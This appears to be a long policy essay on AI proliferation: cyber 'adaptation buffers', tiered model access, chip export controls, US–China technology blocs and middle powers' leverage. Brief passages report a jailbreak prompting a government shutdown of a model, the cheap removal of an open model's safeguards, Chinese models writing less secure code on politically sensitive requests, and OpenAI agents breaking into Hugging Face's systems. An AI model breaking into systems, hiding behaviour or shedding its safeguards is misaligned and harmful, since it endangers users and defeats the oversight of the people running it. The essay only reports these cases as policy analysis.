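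Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for training. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.2 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective.

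Toner would instead use what she calls an *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and spreading widely. During this period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, for example by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. In the system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests) for its Deep Research tool, OpenAI described its models as close to helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the buffer in biology had already begun.

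Other researchers also favour adaptation. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that as developers multiply, it becomes less feasible to control which systems people develop and how they spread, and that such controls block good uses as well as bad ones. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.

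Toner's disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is partly about speed. She admits she would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. A new technique could also make models that are already public much more dangerous, leaving no buffer. If progress were that fast, even a costly and intrusive delay might be worth having. A delay of a year or two is compatible with her view, and she suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want no more than that.

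The buffer exists only when some developers reach the frontier before others. If everyone reached it together, attackers and defenders would get each new capability at the same time. When one or a few developers lead, most potential attackers have to wait. But secrecy can waste this advantage. If a laboratory keeps both a model and its test results private, an electricity company can't prepare for attacks it doesn't know about.

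### How long the buffer is for cyberattacks

Two results on the same test suggest that the cyber buffer lasts about three months. The test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI. Kimi K3 completed it in July, in one of ten attempts, though it was the weaker model and completed five fewer steps on average than Mythos Preview.

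Other comparisons give longer periods. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similar to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, which implies a buffer of four to five months, from April to the release of the weights at the end of August. On Epoch AI's broader cyber index, the lag is six to seven months. The shortest figure matters most for a determined attacker who can tolerate many failures, and the longest for someone who needs a dependable tool.

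"The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and its designers deliberately left a way in. UK AISI therefore spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, a well-secured company network with no planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

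The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and got some extra access through a configuration error. So the result doesn't mean a member of the public could do this with ChatGPT. But UK AISI had expected the test to last much longer.

UK AISI was publishing other tests of GPT-6 Astra by 28 September. If open models follow six to seven months behind, one of them should be able to solve Zero Energy by about April 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards. If the lag is four months, which is UK AISI's shorter estimate, this could happen in late January. Open models may take longer to reproduce such a large jump, but a company planning its defences shouldn't count on that.

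Defenders have made some use of the time so far. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks.

But finding a flaw is only the first step in protecting people from it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that an open-weight model could exploit some flaws after developers had published the fixes but before users received them.

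Attacks rose soon afterwards. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It partly blamed attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to models that run on someone else's computers, so open weights are not the only source of risk.

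None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the NCSC thinks basic security would have prevented nearly all of it. This is partly encouraging for Toner's approach, since the defences already exist, but many organisations had failed for years to adopt them, and a buffer of a few months won't necessarily change that. Papadatos gives the example of a hospital, which can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang that can change its tactics in a week.

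### Raising the floor

A common minimum standard directly targets the least careful developer, and in the example with five developers it cuts the total risk by more than half. But it has to cover the right companies. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, and China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. A standard for open models also has to apply before release, since nobody can enforce one afterwards. The United States and China would have to agree on the standard, or each would have a reason to exempt its own developers.

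Holding developers liable for harm would give careless ones a reason to improve without a regulator having to specify how. Suppose better safeguards cost $50 million and reduce the chance of a $1 billion attack from 40 to 5 percent. They prevent $350 million of expected damage, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would buy them. But a developer worth only $100 million can't lose more than that, so the safeguards would save it only $35 million in expected losses, and it would skip them. Compulsory insurance could correct this. A harder problem would be proving which model an attacker had used, especially if somebody had modified a downloaded copy, and an American court would struggle to collect from a Chinese company. Liability therefore works best on large American developers, which mostly aren't the least careful ones.

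Developers can also share information about threats. This is most useful when their models fail in the same ways, because a jailbreak one company discovers may work on its competitors' models too. Anthropic has proposed a shared standard for judging how serious a cyber jailbreak is, and it invites outside researchers to report any they find in its Fable 5 model. Companies could also warn each other about customers they have banned, who might otherwise open accounts elsewhere. Sharing this information carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down, but it can't repair a model that people have already downloaded.

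The remaining option is to use the lead for defence. The best-shot rule partly applies here, because one excellent model can find a flaw and everyone can benefit from the fix. Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest capabilities into widely used security software and planning how to recover from a major attack. Ament and colleagues want software makers to get fixes to users faster. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

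Defence seems the most dependable of these remedies because it works against models from every developer, including those that no government controls. A minimum standard would do more to reduce the danger at its source, but it needs the cooperation of the least careful developers.

### Whether more suppliers make defenders safer

Some people think the weakest-link argument is incomplete because defenders need capable models too. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an alternative to Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools, not only the customers of a few closed companies. Z.ai said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2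 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

Depending on a single supplier is also risky. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's strongest models over a jailbreak whose severity the company disputed. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that the models were unavailable for about two weeks, after which some 100 vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5 again. During those two weeks Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI found significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The restriction therefore kept the best tools from attackers and defenders alike, leaving defenders with only weaker substitutes.

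But the benefit of extra suppliers shrinks quickly. If each supplier's model has an independent 50 percent chance of finding a given flaw before attackers do, the chance that at least one finds it is 75 percent with two suppliers and 97 percent with five. Going from five suppliers to twenty adds only 3 percentage points. In the first column of the earlier table, the same increase raises the chance of a safeguard failure from 22.6 to 64 percent.

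On these numbers, a few careful suppliers are better than either one or twenty. Similar models may miss the same flaws, which would further reduce the benefit of extra suppliers. But the calculation assumes that every defender can use every supplier's model. If the leading companies serve only large or well-connected customers, a volunteer who maintains widely used software may be able to get only a cheap open model.

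## Tiered access and rival technology blocs

Access to a better model depends on both companies and governments. A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to selected partners or sell it to everyone. Governments decide which countries may buy AI chips, rent compute or use a foreign model. For example, Anthropic might not choose a Polish security firm as a partner, and the US government might class Poland as a less trusted country, as it did in a January 2025 chip-export rule.

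### Staff, partners and the public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited access to about 50 organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners, and the company promised up to $100 million of free use. In June it added about 150 partners in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

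Starting with large organisations makes some sense, because one repaired flaw protects everyone who uses the software. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. But it also thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools, and 200 partners are at most a thousandth of that.

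In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. About three months later, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. For that skill, the partners who joined in June had an adaptation buffer of only about three months, shorter than Anthropic expected. The forecast may still prove right for the industry as a whole, since this is evidence about only one company and one skill.

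Anthropic's next release had two tiers from the start. DW reported that on 9 June the company offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, President Trump had also signed an order under which developers may choose to show the government a new model up to 30 days before their trusted partners get it. The order thus adds a tier of access for officials, between a company's staff and its partners.

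On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

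This release pause differs from the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on the same day, which postpones the next model itself. During the pause, the company can still use a finished model in its own research once its 14-day wait is over. A release pause therefore does little to slow the race and may widen the gap between what the laboratories have and what outsiders can see.

Some people inside the companies would go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. It reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some propose keeping future frontier models inside the companies for good and giving outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. Others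 want to stop training new models.

Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic has a good case, because internal use stops customers from misusing a model, but thieves can still steal the weights, and the model can still act against its developer's wishes. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on unreleased models. A company also has less reason to let outsiders test a model it never releases.

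A secret tier can still be useful when the danger comes from knowledge, which can't be taken back once it spreads. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Nolan had reported rumours about Anthropic a few days earlier. The companies told the US government before the announcement and are withholding their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the findings from the Americans. The secrecy gives defenders time to replace the weak algorithms, but it also lets one government share the knowledge with allies and keep it from rivals.

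### Which countries get the chips

In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with versions that met the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on some of these. The United States restricted those versions too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of an H100's computing speed but is well suited to running finished models.

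In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued what is usually called the diffusion rule, which put the world's countries in three groups.

| Group | Members | AI chips they could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no limit |
| Most other countries | Including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, or twice that with a government agreement |
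| Countries under US arms embargoes | Including China, Russia and Iran | None |

The middle group's limit was low by frontier standards, since OpenAI alone used about 35 times as much compute at the end of 2025. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and trusted companies could apply to build larger data centres. Still, a country in this group would have struggled to become a dominant AI power. The rule would also have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

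The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American firms and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

The administration then began offering incentives. Under the American AI exports programme, which Trump ordered in July 2025, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a whole technology stack, from chips and data-centre equipment to models and applications, and the government helps with finance and diplomacy. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to finished chips. Japan, South Korea, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. All of these except Japan and South Korea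 had been in the diffusion rule's middle group, so within about a year the United States was seeking partnerships with countries whose access to chips it had planned to limit.

Policy towards China changed direction more than once. The administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After a summit with Xi that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is about as fast as an H100 and so more than six times as fast as the H20. From January 2026 officials reviewed applications one by one. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*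 reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of these licensed products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would buy about 77,000 H100s at 2025 prices, or 3 percent of China's stock of around 2.4 million H100-equivalents. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed products. It gave no reason, but the US government had tightened its rules the day before. The older controls remain in force, and the future of the H200 arrangement is unclear.

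Chinese officials have also held back demand. Weeks after the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. This fits Bessent's explanation that China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. For now, that choice leaves them with fewer chips, because Huawei can't make many.

### When a government switches off a model

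In June 2026 the American government applied national tiers to AI models instead of chips. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everybody because it couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

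According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak behind the order had uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

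Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to have its own AI. Their concern is reasonable even if Washington acted in good faith. A hospital or bank that builds its work around an American model now knows that it could lose the model in an evening over a dispute it has no part in.

### China's open stack

China offers other countries models that they can download and keep. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The Republican chairmen of that committee and the House's select committee on China, which investigated Chinese models together, see a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness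 ecosystem binding". Leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investors and subsidised compute.

In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI. The offer suits governments that resented the diffusion rule. They would also give up little by joining, since they could still buy American chips.

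China's openness may not last. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the committee notes reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did so, China would have access tiers much like America's, and countries that had counted on free upgrades would have to pay or fall behind.

### American companies on Chinese models

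The two blocs overlap because some American companies use Chinese models in their own products. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the committees found at three of them. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day between guests and hosts. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor programming tool on a Moonshot AI model, a fact that became public only after an independent developer noticed it. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, and it defined significant use as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.

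None of this requires buying anything from China. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed companies but not what they may download from them. American companies also help build these models. The report cites an estimate in Forbes that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. American agencies also accuse six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, or training on the outputs of American models.

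The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They warn that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). DoorDash's account suggests a milder problem, since the company said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

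The comparison also leaves out who controls the product. Airbnb's Qwen models run on American servers, so Beijing can't switch them off, whereas Washington shut down Fable 5 worldwide within hours. In that respect, a downloaded Chinese model leaves its user less dependent than a closed American one. The report's better argument concerns hidden behaviour. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, and a company can't test for this if it doesn't know which model a product uses.

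The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, and to support American open-weight models. In September Congress advanced a bill with a similar aim, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American firms would no longer have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. But supporting open-weight models conflicts with staged release, because a good American one would be another near-frontier system that nobody could recall, and Chinese developers could download it too.

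### What the tiers buy

Tiered access helps most against misuse, and only for a few months. Access programmes such as Glasswing give some defenders an early start, but they can't restrict a rival's open model. According to the House report, as described by Bot Mutiny, removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model cost about $4,400 and reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

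The argument for chip controls is that they preserve the United States' lead, which gives it room to be careful. Amodei wants to keep the controls and, Mowshowitz notes, backs three bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to report their location. This would make smuggling harder, and the same technology could help inspectors verify a treaty. But companies can use a lead to go faster as easily as to improve safety.

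The United States could also use controls to bargain, offering China more chips in return for inspections or limits on training. So far, it has instead given up part of that leverage for a 25 percent tariff in the H200 deal.

Waiting may also weaken this leverage. Scher and colleagues' plan to cap training depends on tracking new chips from the few companies that can make them. Export controls slow China down now, but they could also push it to build a complete supply chain of its own. That would make later arms control harder, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well, and a threat to withhold Nvidia's chips would mean little.

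Other countries have a similar reason to want their own stack. Suppose American AI is worth 100 a year to a country and a home-grown system is worth 80. If an American cut-off would turn that year's gain into a loss of 50, the country does better with its own system once the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 13 percent. If the country could fall back on a Chinese open-weight model worth 60, its own system would be the better choice only if that chance were above 50 percent. Open Chinese models can thus make it safer to rely on American ones, but they also weaken American threats to cut a country off.

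Tiered access also increases the risk of lock-in, because whoever controls the top tier decides when everyone else may catch up. Courts, journalists and opposition parties will find it harder to judge what the best systems are doing if only a laboratory and its government can use them.

### Whether separate blocs are safer

Two countries that share suppliers can hurt each other by cutting off supplies, but each also has more to lose from a conflict. Separating their economies reduces both effects. In Powell's model, if war would destroy 10 percent of the stakes, a state has reason to fight when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 11 percentage points. If separation cuts the losses from war to 5 percent, a fall of just over 5 points is enough. A nuclear war would destroy so much that lost trade would hardly matter, so this added incentive to fight applies mostly to smaller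 conflicts, such as sabotage or a blockade.

Trade has often failed to prevent war. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade restrains a state only while it expects the trade to continue. Japan got most of its oil from the United States, and when an American embargo cut off that supply in 1941, Japan's leaders chose to fight before their reserves ran out. On this view, the danger is greatest when a dependent country sees its supplies disappearing and has no replacement. China's position is less desperate than Japan's was, because it can make weaker chips itself and its models have stayed within months of the frontier.

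Taiwan is the most worrying case because its factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. As long as China can buy those chips, a war that wrecked the factories would set back both China and the United States. The better the export controls work, the less China would lose if the factories were destroyed, and the more the damage would fall on the United States.

Separate technology stacks protect against shared failures, since a flaw in American software wouldn't disable Chinese systems that don't use it. But shared software gives both governments a reason to get flaws fixed. An American laboratory that finds a flaw in a program both countries use can protect Americans by reporting it. If only Chinese systems have the flaw, American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it.

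The two countries could separate only the systems whose failure would be disastrous, such as military networks and power grids, and keep trading in the rest. The House committees' proposed ban roughly follows this approach and would not cover Airbnb's assistant. Chips are harder to divide, because a data centre can answer customers' questions and help train a military model on the same day.

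## Middle powers as balancers, swing states or a third pole

A *middle power* is a state, or a group such as the European Union (EU), that has real AI assets but isn't at the frontier. In a US–China duopoly, it could play one of three roles. A *balancer* supports the weaker side so that the stronger one can't dominate, as Britain often did in Europe. A *swing state* aligns with whichever side offers more. A *third pole* can act without relying on either.

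When the stronger side makes the better offer, a balancer turns it down, a swing state accepts it, and a third pole can do either because it doesn't need the deal. A middle power can play different roles on different issues. The EU, for example, writes its own AI law but depends on American companies for most of its AI chips.

### When a small third party matters

Suppose that a decision requires 51 percent of the votes, and that the United States has 45 percent, China 45 and a bloc of middle powers 10. Any two of them can form a majority, and none can do so alone. All three therefore have equal voting power, although the bloc has less than a quarter as many votes as either country. If the shares become 55, 35 and 10, the United States can win every vote alone and the other two can't affect the result, even though the bloc's share hasn't changed.

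Even a purely selfish swing state has a reason to behave like a balancer. If its help lets one side reach 51 percent alone, that side won't need to offer it anything for its help again.

By compute, the world already looks like the second case, since Segal puts the American share at about 75 percent. But coercive power works differently from votes. China can refuse an American demand and back up its refusal with nuclear weapons, while a party that loses a vote in parliament has to accept the law. Unlike a party's votes, a country's leverage also varies by issue, so the Netherlands could delay everyone's next chip factories even though it trains no frontier models. And the inputs to a chip can't replace each other the way votes can, so a manufacturer with plenty of memory but no way to print processors has nothing to sell.

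Middle powers also rarely act as a bloc. They compete for the same data centres, and they fear different things. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection in Asia, while Canada and Denmark were resisting American pressure over Greenland at the start of 2026.

### What the middle powers hold

Middle powers' best assets are in the supply chain for AI chips. Akimitsu finds far higher concentration among the suppliers of machines and parts than in model use, where the HHI was only 1,149.

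| Step | Leading supplier | Share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography, which prints the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | 8,100 |
| Making the most advanced processors | Taiwan, all firms | 92% | About 8,460, by country |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | 57% | 4,174 |
| Gallium production | China, all firms | 99% | 9,804 |

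The third HHI is the square of Taiwan's share. Memory also looks more concentrated when counted by country. Akimitsu's figures imply that the other two suppliers, Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, each have 21 to 22 percent. South Korea therefore has almost 80 percent, and the HHI by country is about 6,600. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that every internationally controlled nuclear dual-use good has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

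The Gulf states have money and energy. In the United States, a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu, so a country that can supply electricity sooner has something scarce to sell. The United Arab Emirates is hosting a large data centre for Stargate, OpenAI's building programme, which Chatham House treats as aligning with the United States from a position of strength. But the Gulf states can't stop others from building AI, and their own data centres need chips that the United States could withhold.

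India's huge supply of engineers and market of 1.4 billion people don't give it much immediate leverage, because many of its best researchers work abroad and shutting out American models would hurt its own companies too. India is better placed to be a swing state than a third pole, since both superpowers' companies want its users and it has no binding alliance with either country.

The EU has a rich market and is willing to regulate it. If a developer must change how it trains a model to sell it in Europe, selling the changed model everywhere may be cheaper, which is known as the Brussels effect. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on swing states, treats the EU's approach as one of three rival approaches to AI governance, alongside an American one it calls market-led and a Chinese one it calls state-led.

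In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that the Brussels effect will work well for AI. It succeeded with data privacy because officials could build up the rules before many politicians were paying attention. Now a developer that finds a European rule burdensome can ask the American government to retaliate. Leicht doesn't expect the EU to enforce its rules on frontier models once complying with them becomes costly.

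### Why a chokepoint is hard to use

A supplier with no competitors could raise its price, but for many inputs this would do little damage, because a price rise increases a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Suppose gallium, a metal used in electronics, accounts for 0.1 percent of the cost of a piece of AI hardware. Doubling its price would raise the total cost by only 0.1 percent, whereas withholding it could stop production. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Memory and packaging make up much more of a chip's cost, so a price rise would do more damage there, but losing the supply would still be far worse.

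A cut-off would do damage faster at some steps of the chip supply chain than at others. If Taiwan's factories stopped, the supply of new AI chips would dry up within months. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories could keep working until they ran out of spare parts, and the main damage would be to future factories.

The holder of a chokepoint may not be free to use it. The United States already has some control over the Dutch chokepoint, because ASML's machines contain American components and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept the EUV machines out of China since 2019. Taiwan needs American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea hosts American troops. The suppliers also depend on their sales, and Leicht thinks the leverage is real but that using it "would be economically suicidal".

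Using a chokepoint also encourages customers to look for alternatives. After China restricted gallium, companies announced recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as is now produced, since China's dominance comes from its refining capacity rather than its mineral deposits. Replacing ASML would be much harder, but a cut-off would give both superpowers a reason to spend almost any amount trying.

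Having several chokepoints is not necessarily better than having one. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea all want to stop a reckless American project, a cut-off by any one of them might be enough, but each would prefer that another country do it and suffer the retaliation. This is Hirshleifer's best-shot problem, which produced the most free riding in experiments.

### Europe's numbers

A third pole needs enough compute to train its own frontier models. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion (roughly $35 billion), according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). If 60 percent of that money went on chips, Europe could buy about 670,000 H100s at 2025 prices. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American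 developers, used 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used 1.74 million. OpenAI's chips alone would have cost about $54 billion at those prices. Newer chips will give Europe more computing power for its money, but American developers will be buying them too.

The EU's special envoy for industrial AI has proposed a much larger goal of 15 percent of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). Segal gives China the same share, so reaching it would make Europe a plausible third pole by compute. But world spending on chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and 15 percent of that is about $150 billion, or more than four times the gigafactory budget every year. Von der Leyen has said Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.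 If all €500 billion went to AI compute and world spending stopped growing, it would pay for a 15 percent share for almost four years.

Money wouldn't make Europe independent of the United States. The American company Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of the world's AI processors, so the US government could still stop most deliveries. Threatening to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines might deter a cut-off, but Europe would still depend on the United States. Europe also trails in models. Segal counts three notable models from Europe in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China. On present plans, Europe looks unlikely to become a third pole in frontier AI by 2030.

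### Building, adopting or bargaining

Many governments want *sovereign AI*, AI that they control themselves. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) counts more than 60 national AI strategies but only a handful backed by dedicated sovereign compute. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that together they can preserve some choice. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses "sovereign AI" more loosely, to cover specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging.

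*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the right choice depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. When the gap is small, a country can do well by using AI better than others. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think this is the race middle powers can win. When progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the means and the motive to restrict access, and a position in the supply chain becomes most valuable. Winter-Levy thinks such a position is useful in almost every scenario, which makes it the safest investment for a government that can't tell which scenario is coming.

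That advice helps the Netherlands more than Brazil, but Brazil could build a position of its own. It has about a quarter of the world's reserves of graphite and of rare earths but produces almost none of either.

Countries could also pool their money. Belfield proposes a joint frontier project of governments and companies, led by the United States and including its allies. He expects it to be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or one state. This would give the allies a share in the American pole rather than create a third one. A group of democracies could try it without the United States. One estimate puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, and the group would have to agree on where to build the data centres and who controls the model. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) instead favours small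 groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths.

Forethought, a research organisation, describes a plan in which middle powers act as swing states. They would supply the United States with chips and diplomatic support in return for access to its best AI, and would be willing to turn to China if the United States refused. They would also host data centres, buy shares in American developers and use so much American AI that cutting them off would be expensive.

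A country's threat to leave is more believable the more its access to frontier AI is worth. Suppose withholding chips would cost a country 30 in lost sales and American retaliation. If frontier AI is worth 10 to the country, it would never carry out the threat. If frontier AI is worth 50, carrying out the threat makes sense if the chance of restoring access is above 60 percent. But Taiwan, which has the most valuable chokepoint, is the country least able to side with China.

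Some Europeans reject the whole bargain. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that tying European industry to American laboratories would only deepen its dependence. The disagreement is about who would suffer more if ties were cut. American developers would lose customers, while a European factory built around one of their models might have to stop work. Caffarra's worry seems justified unless buyers can switch at short notice between several suppliers or to an open-weight model.

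### Acting together

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to form a "third path". *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026) argued that countries that negotiate with a giant one at a time compete to be the most accommodating. Carney proposed overlapping coalitions instead, each for a particular issue. On AI, he wants democracies to cooperate so that they don't have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the dominant states and the giant cloud companies. In October, *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) reported that Canadian foreign-policy experts wanted Canada and the EU to draw up a Middle Power Charter at their summit in Montreal. It argued that the charter should put technology at its centre.

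Voting theory gives little support for acting as a bloc. The Shapley–Shubik index, a common measure of voting power, is calculated by having countries join a coalition one by one in every possible order and counting how often each completes a majority. If two giants hold 45 percent of the votes each and a bloc holds 10 percent, the bloc completes the majority a third of the time. If the bloc is replaced by five independent countries with 2 percent each, one of them completes it 43 percent of the time, so together they have more power than the bloc. Carney's case is stronger outside this model, because a giant can threaten a small country in ways unrelated to votes. A coalition could compensate a threatened member for lost trade, which would make such threats less effective.

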